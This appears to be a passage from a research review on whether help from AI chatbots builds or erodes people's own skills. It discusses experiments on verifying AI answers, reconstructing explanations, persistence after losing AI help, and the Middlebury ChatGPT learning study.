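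The result casts doubt on any large benefit from making people commit to a judgement before the AI answers. But this is one study, and it had no group without practice, so it can't show how much either AI group learned. The assistant was also always right, so people never had to catch a mistake. Someone can also give a first judgement by guessing, without examining the evidence.

### What kind of check might teach

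Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* defines a check as an attempt to apply a rule to the evidence. Suppose someone claims that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The relevant rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial. If an AI says the evidence is insufficient, a person can copy that verdict without thinking about who took part. But if the person also has to say which change to the trial would make it support the claim, the verdict doesn't contain the answer, so they have to work out that the trial should have included people who rarely exercise.

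In the theory, attempting a check strengthens the person's memory of the rule, even if the attempt fails, as long as a correct explanation follows. Reading an explanation without attempting the check adds much less. People attempt more checks when they doubt the AI, so an assistant that never errs may teach less than one that people know to be fallible. Their doubt may fade, because in the model their belief about the AI is a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen. Suppose they were told that it is right 80% of the time, and give that statement as much weight as 10 verdicts. After 24 correct verdicts in a row, they will think it is right (10 × 0.8 + 24) / 34 = 94% of the time, and will check less often.

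Trattner simulated people practicing on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and taking a test 90 days later. The table gives the average share of claims they checked and their median gain on the test, compared with an AI that is always right and that people believe is always right.

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| AI always right, and people believe it is | 16% | — |
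| AI always right, but people think it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| AI sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| AI always right, but the question can't be answered without a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about real people. The gains shrink towards zero if people learn nearly as much from reading an explanation as from attempting a check. That could well be true of beginners, who often learn well from worked examples. The theory also covers only short checks that people already know how to attempt, so it offers no solution for students who can't yet judge a proof.

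An experiment could test the theory by giving everyone the same correct AI, telling only some people that it sometimes errs, and requiring half of each group to check its work. If people learn only from checking, the warning should help those who can copy the verdict but not those who have to check. If the warning still helps people who have to check, doubt probably also makes them think harder or read the explanations more closely. This effect could be hard to detect. In the simulations, even when doubt doubled what people learned from each check and explanation, it added only about 0.9 points for people who had to check every claim.

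## What is gained by rebuilding the AI's answer oneself?

A person can check an AI's answer, find it correct and still be unable to produce it the next day. Reconstruction, the third mechanism in Yan and Gašević's theory, is meant to close that gap.

### One answer, rebuilt

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1% of people, and the screening test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The chatbot correctly answers about 9%. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So only about 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease.

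The student closes the chat and explains to herself why a fairly accurate test gives so many false alarms. Healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones. Then she writes out the calculation from memory. If she gets stuck at the 990, she has found a step she read but didn't absorb.

Next she changes how common the disease is. Among patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, perhaps 10% have it. Of 1,000 such patients, 90 of the 100 sick ones and 81 of the 900 healthy ones test positive, so the chance is now 90 in 171, or about 53%. Finally, she looks for a case where the method fails. If everyone who tested positive in the original screening took the test again, the same arithmetic would put the chance for those who tested positive twice at about 50%, assuming the test's errors are random. But if a harmless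 condition causes a false positive in some people, it will do so again, and the second result adds very little.

Alternatively, she could edit the chatbot's answer lightly, changing "individuals" to "people", turning 9% into "roughly one in eleven" and moving the conclusion to the top. The answer would read better, but she would have done none of the reasoning. If an exam asked how many of the bags flagged by an airport scanner contain a weapon, she might not recognize the same problem. She might also come to think of the text as her own. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people wrote up ideas with and without AI, and a week later they misremembered which ones had involved it.

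### Recalling and rereading

The main reason to expect rebuilding to work better than careful reading comes from memory experiments that predate chatbots. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf had some people read pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply a word with the same meaning. People remembered the words they had generated better than the ones they had read, in tests of both recognition and recall. In 2007 Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 SD.

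However, the people in these experiments produced the word without having seen it, whereas someone rebuilding an AI's answer has already read it. Research on retrieval practice (recalling something from memory to learn it) is a closer match. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read short passages about science. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down as much as they could remember of another. They took a final test after five minutes, two days or a week.

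| Final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After five minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After two days | 54% | 68% |
| After a week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment with 180 students, those who read a passage four times remembered 40% of it a week later, while those who read it once and recalled it three times remembered 61%. On a test after five minutes, the rereaders did better, 83% to 71%. They were also more confident that they would remember the passage.

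If rebuilding an AI's answer works the same way, a test at the end of the session could make it look useless or even harmful. Most trials that ask people to rework AI output test them at that point. Any immediate benefit probably has another source, such as people noticing something they would have skipped.

These results may not fully apply to AI. The passages were accurate, so recalling them could only strengthen correct information, but someone who rebuilds a wrong answer practises the mistake. Remembering what a passage contained is also easier than using a method on a new problem. And the students couldn't look at the passage again, whereas chatbot users know they can ask again, so they may have less reason to make the effort.

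AI can also make it easier to practise recall. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of psychological research on AI use, students often know that self-testing works but skip it because preparing questions takes time. The survey cites a study in which people who practised with AI-generated material retained 89% of what they had learned, compared with 73% for people who didn't. If keener students were more likely to use such material, their motivation would explain part of the gap. The study also compared practice with no practice, so it doesn't show whether people learn from rebuilding an answer the AI has already given them.

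### Making people explain the AI's code

Some researchers have tested rebuilding more directly by requiring people to explain what the AI produced. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novice programmers up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One randomly chosen group of 26 worked by hand. Another used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could insert its code with one click. The third used the same AI, but an "explanation gate" blocked its code until participants had explained in their own words why it worked.

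A second AI model, GPT-4o, marked each explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through if the explanation scored at least 3. Saying only that a button adds a course to the list earned a 1. To earn a 3, people had to connect cause and effect, for example by explaining that the program waits for the database to confirm a booking before it updates the list, so the two stay consistent. People who fell short got guiding questions and tried again, and on average they needed 2.4 attempts. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they had only restated the code or the AI's words, as the nursing student did when she swapped "individuals" for "people".

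Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and introduced a fault into everyone's application. The fault made a newly chosen course appear on the screen but vanish when the page reloaded. People had 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group | Application score | Time to build | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 |
| AI, no restrictions | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 |
| AI, with explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 |

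The gap between the two AI groups is about 38 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 14 to 63, so the explanation gate very probably helped. People who had to explain the code kept nearly all the quality the AI added and most of the time it saved. They also repaired the fault about as often as people who had worked by hand, though groups of 26 are too small to show that the two rates were equal. The groups were also not repairing equally complete programs, because the people working by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out.

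People may have learned something quite narrow from the explanations. The gate always prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application keeps track of, and the planted fault was an error in those updates. Of the people in the gate group who repaired it, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The trial is good evidence that explaining a piece of code helps people mend that code soon afterwards. It doesn't show that they would have done better on a different program or a month later.

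Besides requiring explanation, the gate added time and feedback. People who had to pass it spent about 36 minutes writing, reading or explaining code, compared with 18 minutes in the unrestricted group, and they were told what they had misunderstood. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the slowdown may have contributed. A fourth group made to reread the code for as long as others spent explaining it would have helped separate these causes. In the unrestricted group, the six people who repaired the fault had asked the AI for explanations about ten times as often as the others. But they had chosen to, as had the two high scorers in the Trio trial who had AI write their code and then questioned it.

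### Explaining an answer back to the chatbot

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second answered the question, asked users to explain the answer in their own words, and then corrected their explanations. The third argued against the user's view, and the fourth gave hints. Everyone used their chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, and answered an open question after each task.

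On the concept, people who had to explain the answer back scored 2.36 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.90 for users of the ordinary chatbot, a difference of 0.74 SD. On the puzzle, the difference was 0.70 SD. But with about 21 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest result was on the puzzle, where people given hints scored 1.14 SD higher than users of the ordinary chatbot. Users of the ordinary chatbot scored lower on the concept than people who explained it back, but rated their understanding of it higher, at 4.65 against 4.32 out of 5. Having to put an answer into words may at least show people what they haven't understood.

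The ordinary chatbot also differed from the others in ways unrelated to explaining, since it gave longer answers and lacked their buttons for summaries and quizzes. It is unclear whether explaining took extra time. The paper's text reports that people who explained the concept back finished sooner, but the statistics in its tables seem to show that they took longer. They also explained back only about once per task, which is very little explaining for such a large effect.

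In the calculus experiment reported in *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), learners explained their own reasoning, not an answer from AI. One group wrote explanations freely and revised them with AI feedback, another picked explanations from a menu, and a third gave none. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on ordinary problems afterwards, even though practice time was fixed and writing explanations left less time to solve problems. On transfer problems, the people who had written their own explanations explained their reasoning better. But they had also received more feedback than the others, and people who practise writing explanations can be expected to get better at it.

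### Four groups in Argentina

People differ greatly in how much work they put in when nobody requires them to rebuild an answer. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to use a short report with text, a chart and a table to find the cause of a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

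Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions without AI. In one, the boss, who hadn't read the email yet, asked what the root of the problem was. The other two were multiple-choice questions about the chart and a fact from the report.

With AI, people with less education improved by 1.24 SD and people with more education by 0.83 SD, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. On the questions without AI, the less educated group was still 0.17 SD ahead of similar people who had never had the assistant. The more educated group was 0.07 SD ahead, which could easily be chance. These gains came entirely from the question about the cause, which the assistant had often explained. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used AI scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically detectable. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the gains learning, because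 the questions came straight after the task and didn't require people to solve a new problem.

They then divided the people who had been offered AI into four groups, according to whether each person spent more or less time on the task than the median and asked the assistant for help with more or fewer parts of it. In the table, zero is the average score of less educated people without AI.

| Time on task | Help from AI | Score on the email | Score on the later questions |
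|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Shorter | More | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Longer | Less | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Shorter | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help wrote equally good emails whether or not they spent much time on them, but only those who took longer could answer the questions well afterwards. People who combined intensive help with sustained effort scored highest, and Cruces and colleagues conclude that the benefits carried over mainly for them. But the table suggests that the differences associated with time and help roughly add up, with almost no extra gain from combining them. Taking longer went with a score about 0.65 SD higher at either level of help, and getting more help went with a score about 0.2 SD higher at either pace.

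Even the association with time may not be causal. Cruces and colleagues randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose how long to spend and how much to ask. Conscientious people probably take longer and also remember more, with or without AI. The pattern stayed the same after adjustment for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these factors measures how much someone cared about the task. People who took longer also had more time to read the report they were later asked about.

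It's also unclear what the groups would have scored without AI. The people without the assistant are a fair comparison for everyone who was offered it, but not for the most diligent quarter of those people. To estimate how much of that quarter's gain carried over, we would need to know which people without the assistant would have used it in the same way. Time on the task is also a poor measure of reconstruction. Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text in full into their emails, and fewer than one in ten paraphrased it. Some of those who took longer may have rebuilt the argument in their heads, and others may just have read slowly.

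### Working alone first

The memory experiments suggest two ways to order the work. People can try a problem before asking AI, which makes them generate an answer, as in Slamecka and Graf's experiments. They can also ask first and rebuild the answer afterwards, which gives them practice at retrieval. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare the two orders. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with an AI chatbot, a search engine or no tools while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity (EEG). The AI users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

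Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote without it and those who had written alone used it. Kosmyna and colleagues report that those who had started with AI showed signs of being less engaged, and that those who had started alone remembered more. Many readers took this as evidence that people should do their own thinking first and use AI later.

The final session can't support that advice. Only the people who had started with AI wrote without it in that session, so the experiment never compared the two orders on the same unaided test. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, the experiment, raise several further problems:

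- A design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The essay topics in the final session were ones that people had already written about, so familiarity could explain some of the differences.
- The results section says that people who had started with AI quoted their essays more accurately than those who had started alone, but the discussion says the opposite.
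- A brain connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of these connections doesn't mean that a group's brains were less active overall.

They also doubt that quoting a sentence measures learning well, since understanding the argument matters more. In the first three sessions, people who used a search engine were as good at quoting their essays as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help builds up a "cognitive debt". Another researcher, Guido Makransky, says in Jones (2025), *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that students "would and should" use AI differently outside the laboratory.

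The first three sessions are better evidence, though for a narrower claim. People who had AI help with an essay remembered its wording less well, and the students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment likewise remembered less of their own code. The study of health claims that Trattner describes is better evidence about the order of work. In it, people who judged first did no better on a delayed test. But they only had to make a judgement, and trying to write a whole essay or proof alone might teach more.

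### How much of the case is inference

Most of the direct evidence for Yan and Gašević's prediction about reworking AI material concerns what people can do in the same session. Sankaranarayanan's trial supports the idea that explaining AI output helps, but it tested only one kind of task and one kind of fault. Eleftheriou and colleagues' results point the same way but are too uncertain to add much. Neither trial asked people to reproduce the answer without looking at it or tested them on a later day.

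The claim that rebuilding has lasting benefits therefore rests mainly on the older memory research. That research is strong evidence that people remember an accurate text better after recalling it than after rereading it, on tests up to a week later. Applying this to the nursing student and the airport scanner means assuming that remembering an explanation helps people use it on a new problem, and that findings about a text chosen by a researcher also hold for an answer the learner requested. Both assumptions are plausible, but the calculus experiment is a reason for caution about the first, because writing explanations improved people's later explanations more clearly than their solutions.

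A trial could test both steps by giving two groups the same AI answer, having only one group rebuild it, and having everyone solve new problems without AI weeks later. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) describes a seven-week trial with part of this design. Everyone used the same AI agent for the same number of sessions, so a difference between the groups can't come from some people having more sessions. Two randomly chosen groups had to answer the agent's questions from memory, while a third could ask it whatever they liked. But the agent's questions covered the course material, so the trial tests recall of a lesson rather than the rebuilding of an AI's answer.

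## Do people lose the skill, or do they stop trying?

A few minutes with a chatbot are unlikely to erase arithmetic learned over years at school. Yet people who have just used AI sometimes do worse without it than people who worked alone. The AI users may have missed some practice, but they may also have tried less hard, come to expect quick answers, misjudged what they could do, or struggled to adjust to working without the tool.

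### Three experiments with a skip button

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people in total. They counted the problems people solved and the problems they skipped, and took skipping as a sign of low persistence, the willingness to keep working at something hard.

In Experiment 1, 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. One group could consult an AI chat assistant, which could already see each problem, for the first 12, then lost access to it for the last three. The control group did all 15 alone. Experiment 2 repeated this with 667 people and a better design. In Experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They did five of these with or without AI, depending on their group, then three without it.

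| Test without AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% and 1% |

Skipping explains only part of these gaps. In Experiment 1, the AI group solved about 71% of the problems they attempted. If they had skipped as rarely as the control group and solved the extra problems at that rate, they would have gained about 6 points, leaving 11 points of the 17-point gap unexplained. By the same calculation, skipping accounts for about 6 of the 13 points in the reading experiment. People can also try less hard without skipping, by rushing or guessing. In the reading experiment, Liu and colleagues covered the most obvious cases by counting any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

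Participants were told that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so they lost no money by giving up. That makes it hard to tell whether the people who solved fewer problems were less able to solve them or just less willing.

### Why the gap in fractions shrank

The gap in Experiment 1 probably overstates any harm from using AI. Liu and colleagues left 43 of the 163 people in the control group out of the analysis, but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Nobody had taken a test before the assistant appeared, so screening people by their answers would remove people who were weak at fractions and had worked alone, but miss weak people who had copied from the assistant. The remaining control group would then be better at fractions than the remaining AI group, even if using AI had done no harm.

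Suppose, for illustration, that the people left out would have solved 30% of the test problems. Including them would lower the control group's average from 74% to about 62% and the AI group's from 57% to about 56%, shrinking the gap from 17 points to about 6.

Experiment 2 fixed this with a pretest. Everyone did three easy fraction problems alone before learning which group they were in, so any screening by those answers treated both groups alike. The control group also had a side panel with worked examples, so both groups lost something from the screen before the test. The gap was now 6 points. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, it was 7 points, with 78% solved in the AI group and 85% in the control group. Among these people, the AI group skipped 7% of the problems and the control group 5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

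Some differences between the groups remained. The control group's instructions, unlike the AI group's, encouraged people to use pen and paper and take their time, which might itself make people more persistent. In both fractions experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. People in the control group had already worked it out themselves, while people in the AI group may only have read the answer.

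Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar experiment with 704 people, who practised ten fraction problems and then did six new ones alone. People who had practised with an ordinary assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised without AI. The margin of error on this difference is about 8 points either way, so the result is consistent with both the 6-point loss in Experiment 2 and no loss. Copying was also less likely, because the assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. Fewer than 40% of the people given this assistant ever asked for an answer, and about a third never used it.

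### The people who ignored the assistant

The AI group in Experiment 2 used the assistant in different ways, and their test scores differed accordingly.

| Group in Experiment 2 | Solved on the test |
|---|---|
| Had AI, mainly asked for answers | 65% |
| Had AI, mainly asked for hints | 76% |
| Had AI, did not use it | 89% |
| Control group | 77% |

The people who ignored the assistant beat the control group by 12 points. They didn't use it, so it can't have taught them fractions. They were almost certainly already better at fractions, or more willing to work. The control group included similar people, but also people who would have used the assistant if they had had it.

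The same self-selection probably lowered the scores of the people who asked for answers. In Maier and Schwabe's experiment, people who were less confident they could do the task without AI asked for complete answers more often and did worse on the test.

According to Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 61% of Liu's participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. If it harmed only those people and had no effect on the others, the 6-point loss across the whole AI group means they lost roughly 10 points on average, slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the control group. If it also harmed people who asked for hints, the answer-seekers lost less than 10 points.

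Liu and colleagues also found that people who asked for answers did worse on the test than on their own pretest. Comparing people with themselves avoids some of the self-selection. But each pretest problem took one step, while two of the three test problems took more than one. Harder problems would probably lower weaker people's scores most, with or without AI.

### Getting used to quick answers

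Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might give up sooner after using AI. One is that fast help changes their sense of how long a task should take. Someone who has watched an assistant solve fractions in seconds may find two minutes of arithmetic more tiresome than they otherwise would. That makes it more tempting to ask for help again, and each request strengthens the expectation of a quick answer.

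This explanation fits the extra skipping, but there is little direct evidence for it. After the test in Maier and Schwabe's experiment, people who had used the ordinary assistant rated the mental effort at 7.77 out of 9, and people without AI rated it at 7.57. With a margin of error of about 0.36, this difference could easily be chance. The assistant users had asked for complete answers on only 18% of the practice problems, though, so their expectations may not have changed much.

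The same experiment offers some evidence that asking for answers is habit-forming. After requesting a complete answer to one problem, people requested one for the next about 70% of the time. But stable differences between people accounted for most of the variation in how often they asked, so many may have preferred to get answers from the start.

Participants in the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did not give up sooner. They used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then with AI help available to some of them, and finally alone again. The AI revealed the position of one object at a time, for a price in points that the researchers varied randomly. In the last phase, everyone earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved.

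In that phase, the group that had been offered easy access to AI took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI, and accuracy did not detectably differ. People who had lost patience would probably have hurried or made more mistakes, so the group offered AI seems to have been less practised but still trying.

They had not lost skill either. Every group placed more objects correctly per minute than in the first phase. The rate rose by 1.32 in the group with cheap help and by 1.95 in the group without AI, but with about 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Paying for correct answers may have kept people trying in a way that Liu's flat payment did not. The puzzle study also gave people much less help with each request, so it can't show what happens after an assistant has done everything.

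### When the tool disappears

Losing a tool can disrupt people's work for a while even if their skill and motivation are unchanged. The side panels in Experiments 2 and 3 controlled for the change on the screen, but they were a poor control for losing the assistant, because losing a few tips matters much less than losing something that will solve every problem. People were told in the instructions that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but a test of three problems gave them little time to adjust.

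Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The gap might close after a few more problems or a night's sleep, or it might remain. The researchers also warn that the effects of daily use could build up over years until they are hard to reverse. That is possible, but an experiment with one short session can't show it.

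Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study in which people trained at a game, and those who could ask AI for help whenever they liked learned less. The gap remained weeks after training ended, which is hard to explain by a brief disruption.

### Misjudging one's own ability

Liu and colleagues' other explanation is about self-knowledge. People find out what they can do partly by struggling with something and succeeding. Someone who always gets the answer from AI misses this experience, and may give up on a problem she could have solved. Someone with poor self-knowledge may instead overestimate her ability and see no need to practise.

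Studies of calibration, or how well people judge their own ability, have mostly found that people overestimate it. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of 698 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and then estimated how many they had got right.

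In Study 1, 246 people had to ask ChatGPT at least once about each question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 among 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in earlier research. But the ChatGPT users thought they had got 16.5 right. Study 2 added a control group without AI and promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| Study 2 | Correct answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
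|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In Study 2, AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. People overestimated themselves with or without AI, and in both groups their confidence in an answer predicted about equally well whether it was right. Study 1 had suggested that AI makes overestimation worse, but its comparison group came from a different study. Study 2's comparison was better controlled and does not support that conclusion.

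Another limitation is that people using AI estimated their score with AI, and someone can misjudge that without misjudging what she could do alone. In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues did ask people how many questions they would have answered correctly without AI, and the average guess was 11.6. That is about two points above the average in the earlier research, but nobody tested these people without AI, so we can't tell how accurate their guesses were. Fernandes and colleagues say their research can't show how self-assessment affects learning with AI.

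The studies suggest why AI could make it harder for people to judge their own ability. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, and the scores of people using it clustered near that number. In Study 2, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 3.6 for people without AI. A score of 14 might therefore come from someone who reasons well or from someone who copied every answer. A person who sees only that score learns little about their own skill, which may help explain why the Turkish pupils with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less.

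But accurate self-knowledge may not be enough to change what people do. In the research on game training, students said afterwards that they knew overusing AI would hurt their learning, but they still asked for help when they reached a difficult position.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tried to make people more aware by showing some of them a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, but did not tell them to use it less. People who saw the message were less likely to ask for complete answers and solved about 65% of the test problems, compared with 60% for those who had the assistant without the message. The evidence for better test scores is modest, because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. People who saw the message also did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

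The messages did not detectably improve how well people judged their own ability. Before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six problems they would solve, and the accuracy of these predictions did not differ significantly between the groups. The messages seem to have changed what people did during practice more than what they believed about their ability.

### An experiment to separate effort from skill

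Some people in the same experiment earned more points for using less help. They used the assistant less, but their test scores did not improve. This doesn't show whether people try hard on the test, because the points could not be exchanged for money and only rewarded effort during practice. To separate effort from skill, researchers need to vary the reward for doing well on the test.

Researchers could randomly assign people to practise with or without AI. After practice, they would tell a random half of each group that they would earn money for every correct answer on the test, and the other half that they would get a fixed sum. Announcing the payment only after practice prevents it from changing how people practise. If AI users have the skill but aren't trying, payment should raise their scores more than it raises the scores of people who practised alone. If they lack the skill because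 they missed practice, the gap between the two groups should remain.

Other changes to the experiment could test the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People tried less | Paying for correct answers closes the gap |
| People practised less | The gap remains with payment, and on new problems a week later |
| People came to expect quick answers | The gap is smaller if the AI takes a minute to give the same answers |
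| Losing a tool disrupted people | People do equally badly after losing a calculator, but recover within a few problems |
| People underestimated themselves | People solve many of the problems they would have skipped once the skip button is gone |

If the true gap is 6 points, as in Liu's second fractions experiment, such an experiment would need about 3,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that payment had closed the gap. That is three times as many as took part in all of Liu's experiments combined. With a gap of 13 points, as in the reading experiment, it would need about 660, so the reading task is a better place to start.

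Participants would also need supervision. Paying for correct answers gives people at home a reason to use AI secretly during the test, and those who had just practised with it might be the most tempted. The gap would then close because they were using AI again, but it would look as if they had only needed a reason to try.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain every low score after using AI, since the Turkish pupils did worse on an exam that counted towards their grades. It could explain more of the drop in Liu's experiments, where people answered fraction problems for strangers and were paid the same whether or not they solved them.

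## When does help from AI leave people more able on their own?

In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont spent up to 35 minutes in supervised computer labs learning about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic beforehand. About half could use ChatGPT however they liked. A week later, without AI, that half seemed to know more than the other students. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes report the experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. It is the clearest counterexample to the losses in the Turkish and Trio trials.

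### An ordinary chatbot and an unfamiliar topic

Everyone got the same short introductory text and had limited time to write an essay of about 500 words. Students in the AI group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o with no hidden instructions to withhold answers. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Both groups then answered five multiple-choice questions on facts and concepts without any help. About a week later, 97% of the students returned for ten more questions and a second essay on the same topic, again without help. They had not known about these later tests, and none reported studying for them.

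| Unaided work | Average without AI access | Gain from AI access | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 SD (0.04 to 0.53) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 SD (−0.01 to 0.44) |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.3 points | 0.24 SD (−0.03 to 0.51) |

The immediate gain is probably real, but the later gains are less certain because both of their intervals just include zero. After a week, 54% of the test gain remained in percentage points, but about 75% remained in SDs. The figures differ because the second test had twice as many questions. With less luck in each student's score, scores varied less, so each percentage point equaled more SDs.

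Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. About a tenth of the AI group later admitted using forbidden resources during the first test, compared with 1% of the other group. Leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 SD. Contractor and Reyes think cheating accounts for only about a fifth of the gain, based on how much better the rule-breakers scored. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating doesn't affect the delayed results.

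Across versions of the paper, the test results have been steadier than the essay results. The immediate test gain was 0.25 SD in the March 2026 draft, 0.27 in July and 0.28 in October, though the estimated share of the gain (in points) that lasted a week fell from 76% in July to 54% in October. In March, the essays written with AI were better. In July, they were hardly better, but the unaided essays a week later had improved in style and relevance. In October, both sets were better, and the clearest gains a week later were in style and use of evidence. The experiment hadn't changed, so the essay results differ because of how Contractor and Reyes graded and analysed the essays, and they deserve less weight than the test scores.

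### Where the extra learning came from

Contractor and Reyes propose two mechanisms. One is that ChatGPT did some of the writing, which left students more time for the topic. Students with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. The other is that students enjoyed the task more with AI. They rated it about 5.8 out of 10 instead of 5.2, though that difference could be due to chance.

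The shift in time, about a minute and a half of extra reading and searching, is too small to explain the whole gain. Students without AI spent about 15 minutes on those activities, and their scores rose from 31% on a test beforehand to 56% afterwards. Even if all of that rise came from reading and searching, another minute and a half at the same rate would add only about 2.5 points of the 7.2-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from learning more in each minute, which good explanations on request could make possible.

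In their mathematical model, AI can increase or reduce how much a student learns. When she uses it as a tutor, each minute of reading teaches her more, so she has more reason to read. When it writes her essay, her own reading no longer improves the essay, so she has less reason to read. In this experiment, the first effect was larger on average.

In the logs, 56% of the AI group asked ChatGPT to explain something and 29% asked it to draft text. The table compares each kind of user with students who had no AI, based on the research assistant's sorting of the conversations.

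| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Test straight after | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worked with them, for example by explaining | 46 | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD |
| AI did both | 20 | +0.58 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.89 SD | +0.25 SD |
| AI did the work for them | 7 | +0.29 SD | −0.24 SD | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD |

The last row fits the idea that people learn little from work they delegate, but it describes only seven students, who chose to work that way. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the students instead, it put 18 in that group. More surprisingly, the 20 students in the middle row had AI write some of their text and did as well a week later as the students who mainly asked for explanations. If that result holds up in larger groups, having AI draft text may do little harm to students who also use it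 to understand the material.

Students who had worked with AI also judged its effect fairly well. After the second test, they guessed that it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the estimated 3.9. The students who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

### Are guardrails necessary?

A chatbot does not always have to be restricted to help people learn. The Middlebury students used an unrestricted chatbot and learned more than students without one, although in the Turkish trial the unrestricted chatbot was the only one that lowered exam scores.

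Steering learners towards better uses of AI may still be useful. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers did this for some learners using the same AI tool as the others. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, learners using a specially designed programming tutor learned no more than those using ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice on using ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

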